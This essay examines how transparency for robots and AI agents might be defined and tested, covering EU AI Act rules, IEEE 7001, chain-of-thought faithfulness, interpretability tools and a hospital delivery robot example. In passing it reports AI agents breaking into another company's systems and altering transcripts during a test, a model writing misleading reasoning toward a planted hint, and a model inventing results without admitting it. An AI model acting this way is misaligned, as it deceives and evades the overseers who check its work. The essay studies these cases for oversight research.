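Article 13 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product safety law.

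A manufacturer that puts one unit of a high-risk product on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The delivery robot may never come directly under Article 13. Its AI could be high-risk if it performs a safety function, such as preventing collisions, and the law requires an outside body to assess the robot's safety. Software that only makes deliveries more efficient would not normally count. But the 2026 amendment moved machinery into a category to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 13 isn't one of them. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

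Article 50, which requires people to be told that they are dealing with AI, is also missing from the list and from the provisions that the Commission has to carry over into the machinery rules. Read literally, the amendment exempts a robot that is high-risk as machinery from this duty, but not a less dangerous robot. The exemption matters little for a box-shaped robot on wheels, but it matters more for a lifelike humanoid, which could mislead people.

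### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

For other systems, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Under its first paragraph, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Later paragraphs cover marking AI-generated content and deepfakes, which concerns where the content came from more than how an agent works. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

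In guidelines adopted in July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that an interaction can be physical, spoken or written. The guidelines list robots and companion pets among the systems covered, but not traditional industrial robots in closed settings. A program that books flights must disclose that it is an AI agent and who it is acting for.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. An average member of the likely audience should have almost no doubt, and a provider can't rely on the exception if that audience includes children or people with cognitive disabilities for whom the interaction would be less obvious. Visible mechanical parts help make it obvious, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives a dancing robot as an example. A hospital delivery robot is obviously a machine, but a patient might think someone is steering it remotely. Hospitals also have many confused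 and elderly patients, so a clear label would be safer for the manufacturer than relying on the exception.

The guidelines list trust calibration among the purposes of Article 50. A notice can help with that if someone wrongly believes a human is in control, but it doesn't show how often the AI is wrong. Article 50 comes closest to the EPSRC's principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and a robot could comply with Article 50 without explaining any of its decisions. The lowest level for the public in IEEE 7001 is similar, since it requires a system to identify itself and to be hard to mistake for anything else.

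### Is a manual enough?

One objection to IEEE 7001, ISO/IEC 12792 and Article 13 is that a manufacturer could supply all the required documents without anyone understanding the robot. Theodorou and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the EPSRC's principle, yet the first user level in IEEE 7001 requires a manual.

Winfield and colleagues themselves question whether a log is enough or whether people also need an explanation, which would be the system's own interpretation of events and could introduce errors. They also ask whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part but can't understand how it behaves as a whole. They cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

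Their paper offers several replies. Under the draft's definition, information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so an unreadable manual shouldn't count. How well users understand a system also depends heavily on how its documentation is presented. The manual is only the first level, and higher levels require the robot to answer questions. They argue that even a low rating is useful because it shows what is missing, especially in systems that learn.

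The last reply is persuasive. A hospital comparing two robots would benefit from knowing that one logs its reasons and the other doesn't, even if neither is easy to understand. The first reply is weaker, because the definition requires meaningful information but the test for each level is whether a feature is present. An assessor could confirm that a manual exists, and that it describes what the robot does at a blocked corridor, without asking any nurses to read it. Article 13 likewise requires instructions to be "comprehensible to deployers" but includes no test of whether they are.

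The assessor could run a simple test by giving the manual to 20 nurses and asking them what the robot will do when a trolley blocks its way. If only six answered correctly, the manual would not be meaningful to most of its readers, and the manufacturer could rewrite it. The result would depend on which nurses took part and what the assessor asked, so a standard would have to specify both.

The guidelines on Article 50 are stricter about documents. A notice only in a manual, at a web address or in the terms and conditions isn't enough, because people must receive the information no later than their first interaction with the system. This is practical for a single fact that fits on a label, but a nurse would need more than a label to learn how the robot handles blocked corridors, how often it is late and what its sensors miss.

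## Do the definitions work for agents built on large language models?

R5's reports were believable because they came from the program that ran its hand-written plan. The actions of an agent built on a large language model come from a neural network instead of such a plan. Developers train the network on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

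The agent works in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes text, often including reasoning, and then a command such as "search flights". The program carries out the command, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. Language models can now control robots in the same way. The record might include camera images, and other software might turn a command such as "go round on the left" into wheel movements.

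People still write the instructions, tools and surrounding program, but nobody writes the rule that leads from a particular record to a particular command. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that developers don't understand how their AI systems work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was more specific in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that researchers know what happens inside a network mathematically but not what it means.

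The reliability definition still mostly works for these agents, since anyone can count an agent's successes without knowing how it works. So do tests of whether people can predict an agent's next move. The definitions that require reasons work less well, because a language model's explanation of what it did may not match what happened inside it. In a small example that Anthropic reported in 2025, researchers traced how a Claude model added numbers and found two parallel pathways, one for the rough total and one for the final digits. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the traditional method instead.

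These definitions therefore need an extra condition, faithfulness, which means that an account of an action matches what produced it. An account can be true but unfaithful. The report "Trolley in the way" is true if there is a trolley, but unfaithful if the robot stopped because of an instruction to keep still when someone is close behind.

An account of the action could come from three sources. The entries below are invented for the forty-second stop.

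| Source | What it might contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | "10:14:05. Camera: trolley ahead, person behind. Command: wait." | Which observation led to the command |
| Written reasoning | "The trolley may move soon, so waiting is best." | Whether this reasoning made any difference |
| Reading of internal activity | "Blocked path, person nearby, caution" | Whether the reading is right, and whether the person affected the decision |

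### What a log can establish

A log shows what the agent received, which commands it gave and what happened next. It is the easiest of the three to obtain, because every command passes through the surrounding program, which can store a copy. An investigator can check the log against independent records, such as those from the hospital's lifts or the airline's booking system.

A log is less reliable if the agent can alter it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were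 small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones.

Even an untouched log doesn't show why the agent acted. With a copy of the model, however, an investigator can replay the log with one thing changed:

effect of X = P(action | record) − P(action | record without X)

In an invented example, an engineer runs the model 50 times from the moment before the stop. It chooses to wait in 45 runs. It waits in 43 runs when the trolley is deleted from the record, and in 6 when the visitor is deleted instead. The trolley's effect is 0.04 and the visitor's is 0.78, so an announcement that the robot stopped because of the trolley would be unfaithful.

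Replay can also miss causes. If either the trolley or the visitor would have been enough to stop the robot, the robot still stops when only one is deleted, and the engineer has to delete both to find the cause. But replay doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the network or on the model's description of itself.

To test what would have led a learned agent to act differently, an investigator needs a preserved copy of the model as well as the log. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't run this test on that model. The log levels for accident investigators in the draft of IEEE 7001 would not have made the test possible.

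### Does written reasoning give the real reason?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can show what a log leaves out, such as the options the model compared. There is also reason to expect the text to affect what the model does, because the model uses the words it has already written to produce the next ones. So if a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text.

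Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a misleading hint. They mark a wrong answer as correct and look for questions that the model gets right without the hint and wrong with it. In those cases the hint influenced the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Anthropic found that when a Claude model received a hard problem with a wrong hint, it sometimes worked backwards, producing plausible steps that led to the suggested answer. Someone who read only those steps would take them for an honest attempt at the problem.

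Another approach is to measure how much a model can do without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

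The result shows what models can do without visible steps, not how often they leave out something important. But it weakens the argument that hard problems force models to write out their reasoning, because a problem now has to be much harder before that happens. A person takes a few seconds to decide whether to wait for a trolley. Moving through a corridor isn't directly comparable to doing mathematics, but a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without visible steps probably doesn't need to write anything down to make that decision.

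AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they expected. Developers have seen the same trend. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

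"Monitorable" has no settled definition either. Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, defines monitorability as how far people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's definition is close to several definitions of transparency. Under Taylor and colleagues' definition, an agent could be highly monitorable even if nobody could explain its ordinary decisions, as long as its misbehaviour was easy to spot.

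Written reasoning is more useful for catching misbehaviour than for explaining decisions. OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system wasn't running at the time, so this is a company's estimate of how its own product would have performed. The estimate is plausible, though, because a monitor needs only enough suspicious text to raise an alarm. A nurse who wants to know why the medication is late needs the actual reason, which may not appear in text that is suspicious enough to trigger an alarm.

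### Tracing the mechanism

Theodorou and colleagues define transparency as a mechanism that exposes decision making. Reading a model's internal activity comes closest to this definition because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the state of the calculation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean.

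*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an earlier Anthropic experiment as its example of a good test. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that an internal feature for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

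This is stronger evidence than a convincing description, but it is slow to get. Anthropic wrote that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and took a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words. If a 50-word prompt takes three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, an agent's 5,000-word record would take 300 hours. The researchers also traced a substitute model trained to imitate the original, so the parts they named belonged to the substitute. The check on Dallas was more independent because the changed answer came from the original model.

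Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey says a complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Smith and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

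Cammarata is more optimistic about mechanisms, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main function, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

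If the new estimate is correct, many more parts of a network have a plain meaning, which is what Lipton called decomposability. Knowing those meanings wouldn't by itself explain a decision. An engineer could know what every neuron in the robot's model responds to and still not know which combination of them made the robot wait.

### Turning activations into English

The natural language autoencoder has more published tests than any other translation method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced it. The autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation, h, into a short English description. The second produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ, from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close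 to h.

Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 100 and the reconstruction gives an error of 30, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, Šekrst and Geld report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score shows that the description contains enough information to recover the activation, but the description could still be false. For example, if the second copy had learned to link the words "elderly visitor" with blocked corridors, it could recover the right activation from a description that mentioned a nonexistent visitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness.

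They therefore checked their main findings by other means. In one case, a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the line break indicated that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect the internal state to the output, but not that they establish what the state is. In another of the paper's cases, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" changed the model's choices. The state might be a belief about rewards, but it could equally represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers.

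Another objection is that the descriptions may only reword the text the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides good evidence against this, using versions of a model trained to conceal different secret words. Three versions received the same text, but the descriptions gave three different answers, which rewording alone can't explain.

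Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the readings on jobs closer to an auditor's, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible to complete, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. A hospital would worry about the same kind of failure, such as a robot reporting a delivery that never happened. Some readings contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that the model's internal state distinguished the invented result from a real one. The method raised false alarms on only about 1% of honest transcripts. But its success varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

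The readings also contain false statements. One source text announced an event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, and the reading placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the readings became vaguer. Doing so only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

More training didn't always help either. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction, the score that training maximises, continued to improve, but the readings became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and about when a passage of prose was written, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

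Readings of a model's activations do worst at showing whether something caused its behaviour, which is the question that matters most for faithfulness. Bazzani and Mossing tried to use them to tell whether a planted hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and a redesigned reader that drew on more of the model's layers didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

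Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a similar result on a wider set of behaviours. They edited prompts and tested whether a predictor could identify which edits would change the model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations led to better predictions than the transcript alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's readings stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. They usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them.

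So the readings are better at suggesting where to look than at explaining an action. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, they showed early versions treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The researchers followed this lead and found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Engineers could investigate the delivery robot in the same way. If a reading mentioned the person behind the robot, they could replay the log without that person and see whether the robot still stopped.

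Even "faithful" has more than one meaning in this research. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses faithfulness claim by claim and explicitly excludes from its definition whether an explanation describes the model's later computation. An explanation could be faithful in that sense without showing whether anything it mentions affected the action. A hospital that asked for "faithful explanations" would have to specify which kind it wanted.

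### When "transparency" means disclosure by the developer

In AI governance, transparency often refers to what a company reveals about its agents rather than what an agent reveals about itself. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a British government commitment to ensure companies develop the most capable systems securely and "with appropriate transparency". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* instead uses the word for visibility into a model's mechanisms, as a way to check whether the model shares human values.

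Companies usually disclose information in documents such as system cards, which describe a model's tests, abilities and known problems. Public indexes such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index score companies on what they disclose. ISO/IEC 12792, which lists things to disclose, is close to this sense of transparency. An assessor can check disclosure by reading documents, but has to examine the agent to tell whether its explanations are faithful.

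One of the two kinds of transparency can increase while the other decreases. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Publishing that finding made the company more transparent, although the change itself made the model less transparent. If a company instead released a model's weights with hardly any documentation, outsiders could replay the model's decisions and read its activations but might never learn what data it was trained on.

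Disclosure about a model also covers only part of an agent. The robot's manufacturer might buy a well-documented language model, then add its own instructions, sensors and rules about when to give way. If one of those instructions caused the stop, even a complete system card for the model wouldn't include it. The hospital would need the manufacturer's documentation to learn what the instructions were, and a log or replay to find out whether they caused this particular stop.

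## Should the field settle on one operational definition?

A company can disclose a great deal about an agent whose explanations are unfaithful, and a robot can explain every fault without revealing anything about its plans. Both the agent and the robot could arguably be called "transparent". An operational definition could settle such cases, but some definitions would settle them badly, so it helps to work out what a good definition needs before comparing the candidates.

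### What a good definition has to do

The definition should specify who must be able to learn what, and how soon. Ososky, Sanders and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants Of System Transparency And Its Influence On Trust*, describe transparency as how apparent a system's actions or intentions are to operators or observers. They treat it as a property of the human and the robot together, not of the robot alone. If they are right, calling a robot transparent is incomplete without saying to whom. How soon someone needs the information also depends on their role. A visitor needs to know which side the robot will pass on before it passes, but an accident investigator can wait a week to find out.

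Transparency should also be measurable, so that two assessors who examine the same robot reach roughly the same result. Winfield and colleagues accept that it isn't a physical property like energy consumption. But the evidence available to an accident investigator may range from none to a detailed timeline, and a standard can set testable thresholds within that range.

An operational definition of transparency should set a standard that an agent can fail, and measurement alone doesn't guarantee this. The TOROS questionnaire, for example, gives every robot a score but has no pass mark. ISO/IEC 12792 requires only that people receive relevant information, and almost any manufacturer could meet that requirement with a leaflet. A standard that every robot meets is easy to agree on, but it doesn't help buyers choose between robots.

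The definition has to cover both normal operation and faults. A hospital robot works as designed most of the time, and in Kim and Hinds's example, nurses mistook its correct behaviour for errors. If the definition covered only faults, the robot's own software would often determine when it applied. A definition limited to normal operation would be no better, because people most need information when something has gone wrong.

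Finally, the definition should keep transparency separate from the trust and performance that people hope it will produce. Otherwise, no study could show that transparency fails to produce them. The way transparency is measured can cause the same problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues count their scale's correlation with trust and acceptance as evidence that it measures transparency. This is standard practice for questionnaires, but it means that a scale on which clearer robots earned less trust would have looked faulty, even though less trust is the right result when a robot is unreliable.

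The definition of transparency should include understanding, which is different from trust. A display that nobody in its intended audience can understand hasn't made anything apparent to them.

### How the existing definitions compare

The judgements in this table rest on the wording of each definition, not on how well a particular robot might do.

| Definition | Specifies who, what and when | Measurable | Possible to fail | Normal and abnormal operation | Separate from trust and performance |
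|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains unexpected behaviour | What and when | Partly: someone must decide what was unexpected | Yes | Abnormal only | Yes |
| Reports its reliability | What | Yes, against past results | Yes | Both, as an average | Yes |
| Shows the basis of its analysis | What, loosely | No | Hardly | Both | Yes |
| Has a display the operator can follow | Who and what | Yes, by questioning operators | Yes, given a pass mark | Both | Yes |
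| Has a mechanism that exposes decision making | Who and what; timing unclear | Partly: no measure of understanding | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Moves legibly | All three | Yes | Yes, given a pass mark | Only while it moves | Yes |
| Seems clear to people (TOROS) | None | Yes | Yes, given a pass mark | Both | Doubtful |
| Meets a level in the draft of IEEE 7001 | Who and what | Yes, by checking features | Yes | Both | Yes |
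| Produces mutual understanding and trust | None | Partly | Yes | Both | No |

None of the definitions meets every requirement. Legibility has the best measure but covers little, and its narrowness makes it easier to test. A test needs questions with known right answers, and "Which cup is the robot reaching for?" has one. "How does it decide?" can be answered correctly at many levels of detail, so a broader definition has to specify which level is required.

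### Two versions of the corridor robot

Suppose two manufacturers offer robots to the hospital. The robots have the same planner and move the same way, and differ only in what they communicate.

The Announcer is silent until its software detects a problem. Twenty seconds after it stops behind the linen trolley, it announces "Path blocked, waiting" and sends the same message to the ward.

The Streamer never makes a sound. A screen on its back and a web page that ward staff can open continuously show its goal, its current action, what triggered it, and what comes next. Twenty seconds into the stop, they show "Ward 4 delivery. Waiting for trolley to move. In 20 seconds: go round on the left."

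| An agent is transparent if… | Announcer | Streamer |
|---|---|---|
| it explains unexpected behaviour | Yes | Only if a reason on a screen counts as an explanation |
| it reports its reliability | No | No |
| it shows the basis of its analysis | No | Partly: the waiting rule, but not the sensors or data |
| its display lets the operator follow it | No | Yes, if staff understand the page |
| a mechanism exposes its decision making | No | Mostly, but without its capabilities or reliability |
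| its movement is legible | Same as the Streamer | Same as the Announcer |

The Announcer does better under the definition about unexpected behaviour, while the Streamer does better under those about analysis, displays and decision making. A hospital that wanted to know how often deliveries arrive late would reject both robots.

If the usual lift is full and the robot takes another, the Announcer is silent because nothing has gone wrong, while the Streamer shows the change of plan. If dirt covers the left sensor, the Announcer is silent again, but the Streamer may display "Left side clear". That is worse than silence for a visitor who reads it, although an engineer watching the page might notice that the reading never changes.

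Even a single test can favour either robot. Suppose the hospital pauses each robot at various moments and asks nurses what it is doing and what it will do next. In an invented result, nurses with the Announcer answer correctly 90% of the time during faults and 40% during normal running. With the Streamer, whose page they don't always have open, they score 60% and 80%. If a share *a* of the questions concern faults, the overall scores are

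Announcer: 0.9a + 0.4(1 − a)

Streamer: 0.6a + 0.8(1 − a)

The Announcer scores higher than the Streamer only if more than about 57% of the questions concern faults. It would lead by 30 points if every question concerned a fault, but trail by almost 39 if the questions matched a working day in which 2% of moments involve a fault. Neither mix is obviously right, since faults are rare but matter more.

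### The case for one definition

If both researchers reported only which robot was "more transparent", their results would appear to conflict. Results from different fields can appear to conflict for the same reason. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven meanings of the word in AI, including disclosing how a company collects data and publishing enough detail to reproduce a system's performance. They argue that this ambiguity leads policymakers to make vague demands and practitioners to respond with solutions that may not address the underlying concern.

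Vague wording is also hard to enforce. Mei and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection rules call for "meaningful information", which left lawyers and engineers guessing what it meant. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the lack of an agreed definition may make rules on robot transparency harder to apply. Without a clear test, manufacturers can't plan how to comply, and regulators will find it hard to penalise them for failing to.

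A shared definition would also let evidence accumulate. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) concludes that inconsistent displays have limited what experiments can show about Chen and colleagues' model.

A single definition could make pooled estimates much more precise by making more studies comparable. One of Rajabiyazdi's analyses pooled only ten studies. In the earlier invented example with ten studies, the average effect was 0.3 and the 95% confidence interval included zero. With 30 comparable studies and the same average effect, the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.48.

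### The case for several

Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, and they offer theirs only as a workable one. Theodorou and colleagues expect the right amount of detail to depend on the robot's type, its purpose and its user. A military robot usually has a professional operator and can do great harm, so they would have it display and record as much as possible. People using a robot receptionist may prefer a simple overview.

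Skraaning and Jamieson found that the benefits of transparency for component automation didn't extend to an agent, so a definition that suits one kind of automation might not suit the other.

A single definition could also be too narrow. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, argue for a broad notion that includes trade secrets, the public's understanding of algorithms and the market in personal data. A quiz about a robot's next move would cover none of these. If sales depended on such a quiz, manufacturers would also have a reason to train nurses on its questions and ignore everything else.

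Agreeing too early is also a risk. If the field had standardised on Chen and colleagues' model in 2015, it would have adopted a framework that Skraaning and colleagues judged in 2020 to be neither verified nor validated.

The argument from different needs is weaker than it seems, because different requirements can share a definition as long as the definition leaves room for them. A hospital keeps its medicine fridge at 4°C and its wards at 21°C without needing two definitions of temperature. The comparison is imperfect because those requirements differ only in amount, whereas what a nurse needs to know isn't simply less of what an engineer needs to know.

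### One core definition with blanks to fill in

The obvious compromise is a core definition with stated parameters for audience, content and timing. One version would be that an agent is transparent to audience A about content C within time t if

U(A, C, t) ≥ p

where U is the share of questions about C that members of A answer correctly within t, using what the agent and its makers provide, and p is the pass mark. For the corridor robot, the blanks might read as follows.

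| Audience | Content | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ward nurses | Why the delivery is late and when it will arrive | Within 30 seconds of the delay |
| Visitors | Which side the robot will pass on | At least 2 seconds before it passes |
| Engineers | What triggered each action | By the next morning |
| Accident investigators | What the robot detected and why it acted | Within a week |

The Announcer could pass a transparency test with nurses on the cause of the delay but fail on the arrival time. The Streamer could pass with engineers but fail with visitors who are in front of it and can't see its screen. Both results would be useful to a buyer, and they don't contradict each other.

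Assessors should mark the answers against independent evidence of what happened, not against the robot's own account, or a robot would earn full marks for a convincing false message. The definition also has to specify the mix of normal and abnormal situations, because that mix greatly affected the two robots' scores. Samples have to be large enough too. If 16 of 20 nurses answer a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so assessors can't be very confident that the robot meets a pass mark of 70%.

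Experimenters also need the score of people who receive no information from the agent. The difference between that score and the score of people who see a display shows how much the display adds. A buyer should still look at the total score, because a robot simple enough for everyone to understand unaided would gain nothing from a display and yet be perfectly transparent.

Parts of this compromise already exist. The draft of IEEE 7001 combines one core definition with separate levels for each audience, but assessors check for features instead of testing whether people understand the system. Mei and colleagues propose a single ideal, transparency that is appropriate to the user, relevant to what the user observes, and honest. This ideal includes understanding and rules out deception, but sets no threshold for meeting it.

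Someone also has to choose what information the agent shows. Theodorou and colleagues want users to be able to adjust it, and Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested a version of that idea with a decision aid for controlling uncrewed vehicles. Operators used the automation more accurately when they were shown more about it, but letting them choose the level of transparency worked no better than fixing it. For that kind of task, a standard could probably specify the information in advance without much loss.

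A serious weakness of the compromise is that it moves the dispute from the meaning of the word to the choice of parameters, and a manufacturer might choose expert audiences and easy questions. Journals and purchasers could help by refusing to accept "transparent" without the parameters, much as a doctor wouldn't accept "effective" without the name of the disease. An accident may also raise a question that nobody thought to put on the list, so the robot would still need a full log.

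### Seeing into or seeing through?

These definitions all describe seeing into an agent. The opposite sense, seeing through it, is harder to fit into a single definition. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart call seeing into a system "reflective transparency" and seeing through it "transparency-in-use". The second idea comes from philosophy, where a standard example is the hammer that a skilled carpenter stops noticing.

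Neither kind of transparency guarantees the other. Andrada and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who points out that people may understand exactly how a device works but still notice it when they try to use it, because it is broken. People may also use a device smoothly with no idea what happens inside it, and Andrada and colleagues give Facebook's system for selecting posts as an example.

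Andrada and colleagues' main example is a satnav. While driving, a person needs it to stay in the background, and intrusive alerts about every change of route could be dangerous. When planning a journey at home, the same person may want to know why it recommends one road over another and how to change its settings. Seeing through a tool helps people act, while seeing into it helps them reconsider how they use it. Andrada and colleagues conclude that AI systems should offer some of both kinds of transparency, although probably not a high degree of both at once.

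The terms have already shifted in meaning. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* uses "transparency-in-use" for a form of seeing into a system. It also uses "information transparency" as another name for reflective transparency, whereas Andrada and colleagues count it as only one of three types of reflective transparency. The other two concern a system's physical side, such as its energy use and the labour behind it, and its effects on users, such as a driver's declining ability to navigate unaided.

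Confusing the two senses can be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose larger engines made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier models. The flight manual didn't mention it. In two fatal crashes, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS and the pilots fought a system they couldn't understand. Skraaning and colleagues call this a see-through design, but they don't reject all such designs. Electronic stability control in cars also works silently, correcting for lost grip, and saves thousands of lives a year.

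The difference probably lies in what people have to do when the automation fails. Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS's errors, which they could hardly do without knowing about it. MCAS also wasn't transparent-in-use in Andrada and colleagues' sense, which describes a tool that people stop noticing once they have mastered it, as a carpenter does with a hammer. A hidden system can seem the same until something goes wrong, but the pilots had never had the chance to master MCAS.

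A single conceptual definition could perhaps cover both senses by calling a thing transparent to people if it lets them see what they need to see. The robot should stay out of the way while a nurse is treating a patient, but when the medication is late, the nurse needs to see the robot itself.

A single operational measure can't easily cover both senses of transparency. Correct answers about the robot indicate that people can see into it, while the less attention it takes, the better they can see through it. Suppose the Streamer doubles nurses' correct answers but requires 30 glances an hour from each of them. Combining these figures into one score would require deciding how many glances a correct answer is worth, and that rate would differ between a quiet ward and an emergency department. Reporting the two figures separately would be clearer.

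Separate names would also help. Skraaning and colleagues propose "apparency" for the "seeing-into" sense of transparency, a word they credit to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank. Yet they write "seeing-into transparency" through most of their own report, which suggests that the old word is hard to replace.

### Seeing is not understanding or governing

Larsson and Heintz trace part of the appeal of the word "transparency" to a common metaphor in which knowing is seeing. People say "I see" when they understand something, and they call a system a black box when they don't understand it. The metaphor makes transparency sound like knowledge, and therefore like a good thing.

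In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) attack the reasoning this encourages, that people who can see inside a system will understand it and that people who understand it can govern it. They argue that neither step is reliable. Engineers with complete access to image-recognition systems have been unable to find the cause of serious errors. Organisations can also hide important information by releasing too much, for example by answering a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. The Streamer could have a similar effect by displaying thousands of plan elements a minute.

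Ananny and Crawford also draw on education research on how people learn about complex systems by interacting with them. Some children's construction kits hide certain mechanisms so that learners can experiment with others. A nurse who pushed a trolley in front of the robot a few times might learn its waiting rule faster than one who watched its screen.

A definition that requires correct answers deals with much of this first criticism, since a flood of data would produce poor scores and the test could allow hands-on practice. It doesn't deal with the second, because every nurse might know that the robot waits forty seconds and still be unable to get anyone to shorten the wait. Ananny and Crawford warn that revealing problems to people who can't act on them may only make those people cynical. Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable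 without a critical audience.

Ananny and Crawford would look across a system instead of only inside it. In the corridor, that means asking who leaves trolleys there, who set the waiting time, what a software update changed and whether the hospital's contract lets it demand a different rule. Most of those answers are not in the robot, but its log would show how often trolleys block its way and how long it waits, so looking across the system still depends partly on looking inside the robot. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary for accountability, though not sufficient.

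A definition of transparency cannot give the hospital the missing power to act, and including that power in the definition would again mix the property with its hoped-for effects. The hospital would have to secure the power separately, for instance through a contract clause that names who reviews the robot's logs and who can order the manufacturer to change the forty-second rule.
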